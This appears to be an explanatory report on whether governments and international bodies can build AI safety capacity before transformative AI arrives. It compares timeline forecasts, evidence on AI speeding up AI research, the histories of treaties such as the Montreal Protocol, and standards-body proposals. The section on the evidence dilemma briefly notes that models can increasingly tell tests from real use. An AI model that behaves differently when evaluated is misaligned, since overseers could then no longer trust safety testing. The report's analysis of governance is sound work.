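# Whether institutions can learn to coordinate before transformative AI arrives

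## What the question asks and where AI timelines stand

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. AI timelines are forecasts of when it will arrive, or of when AI will reach a specified threshold close to it. Many researchers expect such systems to bring serious dangers as well as benefits. The dangers include helping people make biological weapons and humans losing control of the systems. Safety capacity is the staff, expertise, legal powers, technical tools and agreements needed to detect and reduce these dangers. Detecting and reducing them also takes coordination, in which several actors adjust what they do to avoid an outcome that none could avoid alone. A company that halts a risky project by itself may just leave the work to a competitor, and a government may reason the same way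 about a rival country.

Governments, AI companies and international bodies have begun to build safety capacity. Whether they can build enough before transformative AI arrives depends on how fast they build it and how fast AI advances.

### Two waiting times

Let C be the number of years until adequate safety capacity exists, and A the number of years until transformative AI arrives. The question is how likely C is to be smaller than A, a probability written P(C < A).

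A and C are both uncertain, so each is a probability distribution over possible dates. Experts disagree widely about A, and most are unsure of their own estimates. C depends on elections, crises and negotiations whose timing nobody can predict, and on how much capacity counts as adequate, which rises with the power of the systems. Comparing only the best guesses for A and C ignores this uncertainty. Even if the middle estimate is ten years for C and twelve for A, transformative AI may still have a large chance of coming first.

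The two times may also be correlated, which can change the probability that capacity arrives first even if the odds for each time stay the same. Suppose that transformative AI takes either 5 or 20 years, at even odds, and that safety capacity takes either 3 or 10 years, also at even odds. If the two are independent, capacity arrives after AI in only one of the four equally likely combinations (AI in 5 years, capacity in 10), so P(C < A) is 75%. If capacity always takes 3 years when AI takes 5, that combination never occurs and the probability rises to 100%. If capacity always takes 10 years when AI takes 5, it occurs half the time and the probability falls to 50%.

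Both kinds of correlation have plausible causes. Rapid, visible progress can alarm governments into acting sooner, and AI can help make AI safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that help to come but doubts that it will match the possible speed-up in AI's capabilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. However, rapid progress also raises the reward for being ahead, which can make companies more secretive and governments less willing to accept limits on themselves.

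Safety capacity can also affect A directly. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. If companies kept such an agreement, transformative AI would arrive later, and institutions would have gained the extra time through their own action.

### Three steps of institutional progress

People who say that coordination is improving can mean that a new body or law exists, that it has the staff and powers to act, or that it changes what developers do. A national AI safety institute exists once a minister signs the founding order. It can act once it has a budget, engineers who can test models, and a legal right to inspect them before release. It has changed behaviour only when a company delays or alters a model because of what the inspectors found.

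Progress can stall after any of these steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. The count doesn't show whether any company trained or released a model differently because of a framework, and the report notes that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary.

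In the comparison of waiting times, C has to be the time until behaviour changes, because a law that nobody enforces doesn't reduce the danger. But the existence of a law or institute is by far the easiest step to check, so counting new ones can make C look shorter than it is.

### Terms used in forecasting

A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty past technologies posed dangers across borders and that governments agreed on binding limits for four of them within ten years. The base rate for such agreements would be 20%.

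A *reference class* is the set of cases chosen as comparable. If an analyst leaves out twelve of the twenty technologies because few people feared them much, the same four successes are now out of eight cases, and the base rate rises from 20% to 50%. Much of the disagreement about institutions comes from using different reference classes.

A *median forecast* is either the middle value in a group's forecasts or the date by which a single forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening. If five people answer 2029, 2031, 2038, 2050 and 2090, the median is 2038, and it would still be 2038 if the last answer were 2300.

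*Resolution criteria* are the written rules for judging whether a forecast event has happened. For "an international agreement on AI by 2030", the criteria might require a ratified treaty with inspections or just a joint statement. The same person could reasonably give the joint statement a 90% chance and the treaty 5%.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is an ongoing survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments). Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that can do most human intellectual work.

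Several individuals have published their own timelines. The philosopher Toby Ord gives his probability distribution in Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, which also reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario and a leading proponent of short timelines. Kokotajlo later debated Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and Patel (2026) summarised their positions in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Two weeks before the debate, Patel (2026) had announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writing that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

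| Forecaster and date | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that a commercial AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
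| LEAP superforecasters, April to May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2047 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Most likely year 2028, median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
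| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | The same; also full automation | About 20% before 2029; median 2040 for full automation |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly as early as 2027 |

The rows use different thresholds. Ord's is the closest to transformative AI as defined above, because it includes an effect on the world. Patel's and Kokotajlo's concern only ability. LEAP's adds a cap on cost and requires a majority of the panel to agree, both of which make its date later. LEAP's 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. The panel puts the chance of that at 80%, and half of that gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so its unconditional midpoint is after 2050.

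In another LEAP question, closer to this report's subject, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and 11% to the level above it, where the scale places the rise of humans. Together, these amount to about a one-in-three chance of change on a civilisational scale within fourteen years. The outcome they considered most likely, at 35%, was an impact like that of electricity. Experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier had both raised their forecasts of AI's impact, superforecasters by about twice as much.

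The panel's dates may well be too late. When the survey opened, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, at an 80% success rate. The median expert expected that figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. By 8 May, before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Forecasters' record on questions a year or two ahead is weaker evidence about thresholds further off, but most of their errors were underestimates.

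Each forecaster also spreads probability over a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord's median is twelve years away, but he gives about a 20% chance of arrival within five years and concludes that plans should cover the whole range. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he gives a 20% chance that AI will outperform any human expert before 2029. In their debate, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between 20% and more than 50% is not huge, and that society needs a plan at either figure.

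### How much faster AI development has become

Patel's revision rests partly on evidence that AI now speeds up AI research. The most detailed study comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From mid-August to late October 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi quotes their conclusion at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

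The central measurement is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This means Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in a year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they attribute around 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. They saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though their view shifted several times as more data came in.

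Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, though much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the gain in harder work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

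The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has since offered a more deflationary explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread begun that year. The pace of OpenAI's models doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Anthropic's models showed no such jump then, so their doubling in late 2025 could be the same one-time gain, arriving a year later. METR's researchers leave some room for this explanation, since they accept that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025.

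There is a similar argument about a second set of data. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki released the company's record of log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models since 2022. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, interprets the change as OpenAI catching up by applying two years of ordinary human research at once, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's own explanation is fairly similar, crediting mainly long-term research and investment in compute, and automation only in part.

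Benchmarks may also overstate how much useful work AI can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in practice than the popular forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* are mixed. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code to serve models, and people remained central to the research.

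These readings imply different values of A. If development has doubled its pace once and now holds steady, a capability that was eight years away at the old pace is four years away. If AI's help with research compounds, it is less than four years away. If the gains are mostly limited to benchmarks, the wait shortens by much less. The evidence favours some real acceleration, and the deflationary accounts mainly concern whether it will continue to build.

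### The mismatch of speeds, and whether time helps

Policymakers are short of evidence as well as time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Testing has also become less reliable because models can more often tell a test from real use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed a dramatic acceleration in AI progress as one plausible path to 2030 if AI began to speed up AI research. By November, METR had evidence that this had begun, but most of that evidence was held inside one company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by NDTV, said that outside observers and policymakers struggle to tell how fast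 research is going because most of it happens within the leading laboratories.

An older dispute is about whether coordinating against building dangerous AI gets easier or harder over time. One view is that it is close to impossible at any time, because getting people to refrain from something valuable requires monitoring and the compliance of everyone able to do it, and a single defector is enough to defeat the effort. A joint project needs only enough willing participants, so a dozen countries can build a telescope while the rest stay out. People who hold this view would put their effort into technical safety research and try to finish it before anyone builds the dangerous system.

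The weak point in that argument is the word "everyone", because only actors who can afford the necessary chips and data centres have to comply, and at the frontier these cost many billions of dollars. But the number of such actors can change, as can their willingness to comply. In Forethought's essay, Ord imagines the world of 2035. Double-digit unemployment and strong public feeling about AI could make strict regulation politically possible where it is not today. But by then export controls might have pushed China into building a leading chip industry of its own, which would remove a point of control, and people who warned of AI risk might have lost their credibility after years without a catastrophe.

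The timing of a pause raises the same issue. Patel gave the Kokotajlo and Erdil debate the subtitle "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", which is a case for waiting until the danger is plainer. But each year spent gathering support uses up a year of A, and if AI is accelerating its own development, more progress happens in later years than in earlier ones. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on one step that need not wait for wider public understanding, which is to stop antagonising China if superintelligence is likely to require a global treaty.

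## How long treaties and international bodies have taken

A global treaty on superintelligence would have to pass through the same stages as earlier treaties. Somebody makes a serious proposal, governments open formal talks and sign a text, enough of them ratify it to give it legal force, and inspections or rules begin to work. Eleven past efforts, some of which failed, show how long each stage can take.

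| Effort | First serious proposal to formal talks | Talks to signature | Signature to entry into force | Entry into force to first working inspections or rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Dec 1953 to Feb 1956: 2.2 years | To Oct 1956: 8 months | To July 1957: 9 months | First inspection in 1962: about 5 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (no nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water) | Apr 1954 to Oct 1958: 4.6 years | To Aug 1963: 4.8 years | To Oct 1963: 2 months | Ban applied at once; no inspections |
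| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Oct 1958 to Aug 1965: 6.8 years | To July 1968: 2.9 years | To Mar 1970: 1.7 years | First safeguards agreement in Feb 1972: 1.9 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 to Mar 1980: about 12 years | To Jan 1993: 12.8 years | To Apr 1997: 4.3 years | First inspections in June 1997: under 2 months |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | Apr 1983 to Dec 1986: 3.7 years | To Sept 1987: 9 months | To Jan 1989: 1.3 years | First limits in July 1989: 6 months |
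| Ottawa landmine treaty | Oct 1992 to Oct 1996: 4 years | To Dec 1997: 1.2 years | To Mar 1999: 1.2 years | Ban applied at once; four years to destroy stockpiles |
| High seas treaty (marine life outside national waters) | Nov 2004 to Sept 2018: 13.8 years | To Sept 2023: 5 years | To Jan 2026: 2.3 years | First meeting of the parties due by Jan 2027 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Nov 2020 to Feb 2022: 1.3 years | Adopted in May 2025; not yet open for signature | Pending | Pending |
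| Baruch Plan (international control of atomic energy) | Nov 1945 to June 1946: 7 months | Talks ended without agreement in 1949 | Never | Never |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Apr 1954 to Jan 1994: 39.8 years | To Sept 1996: 2.7 years | Not in force after 30 years | Monitoring stations already run; no on-site inspections |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 to Nov 2026: 13 years to a mandate to develop rules | Text due by 2028 | Pending | Pending |

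The starting dates involve judgement. The count for the Montreal Protocol starts in 1983, when the Nordic countries proposed binding limits, but it could start nine years earlier, with the first scientific warning.

Seven of the eleven agreements have entered into force, a median of nine and a half years after they were first seriously proposed. Their combined time was about 47 years before formal talks began, 28 years in talks and 12 in ratification. An estimate that counts only from the start of formal talks therefore leaves out more than half of the total. The Council of Europe's AI convention took about two and a half years from the first meeting of its drafting committee to signature, but another committee had been studying the idea since 2019.

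Counting the four unfinished efforts raises the median to at least eleven years. Only the IAEA gained legal force within five years of being proposed. At the historical pace, an AI treaty would take effect at about the same time as transformative AI arrives if Ord's median forecast of 2038 is right, and years too late if Kokotajlo's median forecast of 2030 is right.

Serious proposals for international AI governance are already at least three years old. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed an international scheme to certify countries whose AI rules meet common standards. The table probably makes treaties look faster than they are, because it leaves out most of the proposals that never reached formal talks.

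### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and its manufacturers found replacements for that use quite easily. International talks began in 1982. The European Community, whose companies exported CFCs, resisted the limits that the Nordic countries wanted, and in March 1985 governments settled for the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and further talks but did not limit CFCs.

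Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. The "ozone hole" alarmed the public, but nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates based their arguments on models of global ozone loss instead of the hole.

In September 1986 the main American trade group for CFC users and producers then accepted the idea of international limits, partly because it feared that Congress would otherwise restrict only American companies. DuPont, the largest producer, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

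Talks on the protocol opened that December and took nine months. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs in 1989 and halve it by the end of the 1990s. The protocol needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, provided that those countries accounted for two thirds of world consumption. Its parties also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside it, so countries that stayed out would lose those sales.

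The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol also made its limits easy to tighten. A two-thirds majority could deepen the cuts for every party without a new round of ratification. The original treaty called only for halving CFCs, which was too little to save the ozone layer. In 1990, three years later, the parties used this power to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They could act this quickly because they had already agreed on how to strengthen the treaty.

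### The Chemical Weapons Convention

A 1925 protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. Disarmament negotiators in Geneva put chemical and biological weapons on their agenda in 1968 and soon separated them, because a biological ban looked easier. They finished the biological treaty in 1972 by leaving out inspections. Governments thought a chemical ban would be worthless without inspections, because armies held large, usable stockpiles and an ordinary chemical plant could make the ingredients.

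The United States and the Soviet Union held private talks on chemical weapons from 1977 to 1980, but these broke down as relations worsened after the invasion of Afghanistan. The Geneva conference of about forty states set up its own working group in 1980. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of any site at short notice, which the Soviet government called a licence to spy. Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted the principle in 1987, and American officials then began to worry about their own secret sites. The eventual compromise, "managed access", lets inspectors into a suspect site but allows the host to cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

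Iraq used poison gas throughout its war with Iran, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in a gas attack on Halabja. Governments condemned chemical weapons at a conference in Paris in January 1989, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva did not finish the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention until September 1992. In January 1993, 130 states signed it within three days, but it did not receive the 65 ratifications needed to bring it into force until late 1996.

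While countries were ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, a preparatory commission in The Hague wrote procedures and trained inspectors, who started work within weeks of the convention's entry into force. By contrast, the IAEA carried out its first inspection about five years after it was founded. Destroying the chemical weapons took much longer. The United States eliminated the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline.

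### Why Montreal was faster

Verification explains much of the difference. Parties to the Montreal Protocol report their own production and trade in a few substances made in a small number of large factories. Negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty had to design intrusive inspections of armies and private companies. Verification also slowed the test ban. American, British and Soviet negotiators spent almost five years arguing mainly over how many inspections they would need to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. In July 1963 they dropped underground tests from the ban and finished the treaty in ten days.

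CFC producers could expect to sell substitutes. The superpowers agreed to chemical disarmament only after their militaries decided the weapons were of little use. In both cases, agreement came when the main owners of the dangerous product could give it up without losing much.

The number of governments whose consent was required is a better guide to how long a treaty took than the number of parties. Only three governments negotiated the test ban, and it still took years. The Montreal Protocol needed just eleven ratifications to take effect, while any member of the Geneva conference could block the Chemical Weapons Convention.

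Both negotiations were already under way, after years of technical work, when a visible shock occurred, so the presence of a shock doesn't explain the difference between them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after news of the ozone hole, and the chemical weapons treaty almost five years after Halabja. Two cases can't show how much each factor contributed, but the pattern fits the rest of the table fairly well. The Ottawa treaty, for example, was quick and has no routine inspections.

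Frontier AI resembles the CFC industry in that few companies can build the most powerful systems, and they depend on a few chip suppliers. But a data centre, like a chemical plant, can serve harmless or dangerous purposes, and governments would guard what goes on inside it. A developer that stops training stronger models can keep selling its existing ones, but nobody offers a safe substitute for what the stronger models would do. The chemical case is therefore the closer precedent for a treaty that limits training, unless the parties can find a restriction as easy to check as the 1963 ban on above-ground nuclear tests.

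### Agreements that failed or stalled

The Baruch Plan is the clearest case of technology moving faster than diplomacy. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, with punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from taking effect.

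The commission gave up in July 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb a month later. In 1948 the CIA had estimated that the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Officials who thought they had seven years from Baruch's speech to reach agreement had only three. Most recent errors in AI forecasts have also come from expecting developments later than they happened.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would also ban underground tests, is finished but not in effect because one clause requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear reactors. Nine of those ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. If the treaty had required only a modest number of ratifications, as the Montreal Protocol did,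 it would have been in force for decades, though without some of the countries that matter most.

The treaty has still had some effect. The organisation preparing for it runs a worldwide network of sensors, and none of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers announced a nuclear explosion in the twenty years after signing. A treaty can therefore change behaviour before it has legal force. India and Pakistan, which had not signed, tested bombs in 1998.

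Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are the nearest precedent involving AI itself. Campaigners demanded a ban in 2013, and governments began discussing it the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that progress was slow because the convention requires consensus, so any one of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block an agreement.

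In November 2026 seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Around 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Government experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states had backed a UN resolution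 calling for negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The landmine campaign met the same obstacle in the same convention, whose members failed to agree on a ban in 1996. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere and had a treaty ready for signature fourteen months after its first conference. China, Russia and the United States stayed out, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia, including Finland and Poland, gave notice that they were leaving. A similar group could write a treaty on autonomous weapons quickly, but the countries with the most advanced ones would probably not join. Such absences would do more harm to a treaty on dangerous AI, since one reckless developer could harm everyone.

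European leaders proposed the Pandemic Agreement during the first year of COVID-19, and the World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025. This looked like a fast success, but the delegates had postponed the hardest question to an annex, which will set the share of vaccines and drugs that countries receive in return for sharing samples and genetic data of the new pathogens used to develop them. Governments cannot ratify the agreement until the delegates settle that question, as Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) explains.

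The annex was originally due in May 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. After further talks that November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave a new target of May 2027. "The deadline is the next pandemic," WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the delegates. Disputes over who profits from genetic material also slowed the high seas treaty, and negotiators on AI could face similar disputes if poorer countries ask for access to advanced systems in exchange for accepting limits.

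Even an additional agreement under an existing treaty can take years to take effect. Governments adopted a protocol against illicit tobacco trade in 2012, and it came into force in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. The same article lists the cost of negotiation and the long wait for benefits among the main disadvantages of treaties.

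### Whether treaties achieve their aims

A treaty may have no effect even after it enters into force. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of whether treaties work. The researchers looked for every quantitative study of what a treaty involving more than two countries had achieved. Steven Hoffman wrote in Democracy Without Borders that, in a ten-year project, they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 such studies. Co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that only 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine, and that those 82 covered 53 treaties.

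The studies measured outcomes as different as trade, pollution and child labour. To compare them, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty. They then averaged these statistics by policy area and tested whether treaties' design features were associated with better results. Their published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed comparisons by policy area, enforcement and number of countries, so they are less likely to have chosen those comparisons after seeing the results.

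Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. On average, those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit. In those areas, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing body, was the only design feature they could link to better results. They found no such link for complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms. Treaties from economic organisations did better than those from UN agencies, and effects seemed to shrink as the number of negotiating countries grew.

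Poirier and Hoffman also found that studies reported larger effects when they measured from the date of signature than from ratification or entry into force. They suggest that the negotiations themselves may change what governments regard as normal. If so, an AI treaty could start to work a year or more before it has legal force. A less encouraging possibility is that governments tend to sign when they have already decided to change, so the change would have happened anyway.

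The findings are a limited guide to AI. The 53 treaties are a tiny fraction of more than 250,000, and researchers chose to study them partly because data existed. A Z-statistic also combines the size of an effect with the precision of the study, so a small effect in a large data set can produce a higher Z-statistic than a large effect in a small one. Security treaties are especially hard to assess, because success means a war or weapons programme that did not happen. Averages can also hide individual successes. Environmental treaties as a group showed no clear benefit, but the Montreal Protocol's parties have eliminated almost all production of the substances it first controlled.

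Findings about a single treaty can rest on very little evidence. Poirier and Hoffman name the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as the treaty with the most harmful effects, including more child labour. However, *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* is, by its own account, only the second quantitative study of the treaty's adoption, and the first found a weak benefit for measles vaccination. Even the success of trade treaties is disputed, since the first major estimate of how World Trade Organization membership affects trade found no significant effect and later estimates differ.

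The result on enforcement is probably the most useful for AI, because it is consistent with the history of individual treaties. The parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, and almost every country eventually did. An AI agreement that only called for governments and companies to publish information would lack enforcement, and treaties without enforcement have a weaker record.

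### A standards body founded by declaration

Some advocates of AI governance would therefore skip the treaty. Trager (2026), co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, writes in *Foreign Affairs* that he sees little hope at present that China and the United States will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He proposes an international standards body instead, which he believes governments could build within months.

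The body would write safety standards, which its members would turn into national law. The standards might bar companies from releasing models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under close supervision and with a way to stop the process. The body would certify countries that comply and publish a list of those that don't. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. For example, the Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips from uncertified countries, and South Korea could withhold memory chips.

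Under Trager's design, the international body's staff could read American laws and executive orders to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. National regulators would enforce those rules, and no international inspector would enter a company. This avoids much of the verification problem that held up the chemical treaty, but it creates a new one, because a country can pass a good law and not enforce it. Trager suggests collecting data from the companies that supply computing power and having leading developers share information directly, and he accepts that the system would have gaps.

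His main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. G7 leaders created it in July 1989 with a short passage in a summit declaration. It judges whether countries' laws and regulators are adequate, and puts countries that fail on a "grey" or "black" list. Banks then avoid the listed countries for fear of fines and losing access to dollars. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow the standards. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, also prefers this model to nuclear arms control. She points out in Fortune (2026) that private companies develop advanced AI on commercial infrastructure, whereas nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities.

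The FATF started quickly, issuing its first forty recommendations in April 1990, nine months after the summit that founded it. But it did not publish a blacklist until June 2000, almost eleven years after its founding. The list named 15 jurisdictions, including Russia, Israel and Panama, and several of them soon changed their laws. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, dates the great expansion of anti-money-laundering work to after the attacks of 11 September 2001, twelve years after the FATF's founding. On the same schedule, an AI body founded in 2027 would have standards in 2028 and its first blacklist in 2038, the year of Ord's median estimate for transformative AI.

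The two other organizations Trager uses as models took even longer to start checking on their members. Governments wrote the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization in five weeks in 1944, but the organization did not start auditing national safety regulators until the 1990s. The International Maritime Organization's founding treaty took ten years to enter into force, and the organization's audits of its members became compulsory in 2016.

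A new body need not repeat those delays. The FATF spent part of its first decade evaluating its own members and working out methods that an AI body could copy. Once it existed, it could also act fast. Its members agreed on new rules against terrorist financing within weeks of the 2001 attacks. Those rules would surely have come much later if the members had needed to create the organisation first. This is the best reason to found even a weak AI body soon.

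The balance of power is a harder problem for Trager. The FATF's blacklist frightens banks because the United States backs it and controls access to dollars. In AI, the United States and China are the countries whose companies most need restraint. Trager thinks both would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. But the suppliers he counts on would have to threaten the United States or China with a loss of trade, and several of them rely on American military protection. G7 leaders could found the body without China, but Beijing would then see it as another set of export controls.

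Trager is right that the FATF changed the behaviour of states, which passed laws and set up regulators. Its effect on crime is less clear. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. An AI body could similarly lead many countries to pass good laws without changing developers' behaviour enough.

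Trager's estimate of months is credible for a founding declaration, and a first set of standards could follow within a year. Judging by the history of all three models, real pressure on countries that fall short would take much longer. Whether AI governance could move faster depends largely on the United States and China, and on whether a crisis pushes them to act, as the 2001 attacks pushed the FATF's members.

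## How often governments reform, and what crises change

A standards body like the one Trager proposes would rely on national governments to pass and enforce its rules. Governments can also regulate AI companies without waiting for an international agreement. The United States is the easiest place to measure how often governments change policy when organised groups ask them to, because lobbyists there must report what they work on.

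The most careful count comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). Its sample was meant to represent everything lobbyists work on, including proposals that nobody else notices. Earlier researchers had mostly studied famous disputes or bills that got close to a vote, which makes change look more common than it is. Baumgartner's team drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to those that filed more reports, and asked a staff lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had dealt with.

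The study covered 98 issues, ranging from permanent normal trade relations with China to the fees of clinical social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

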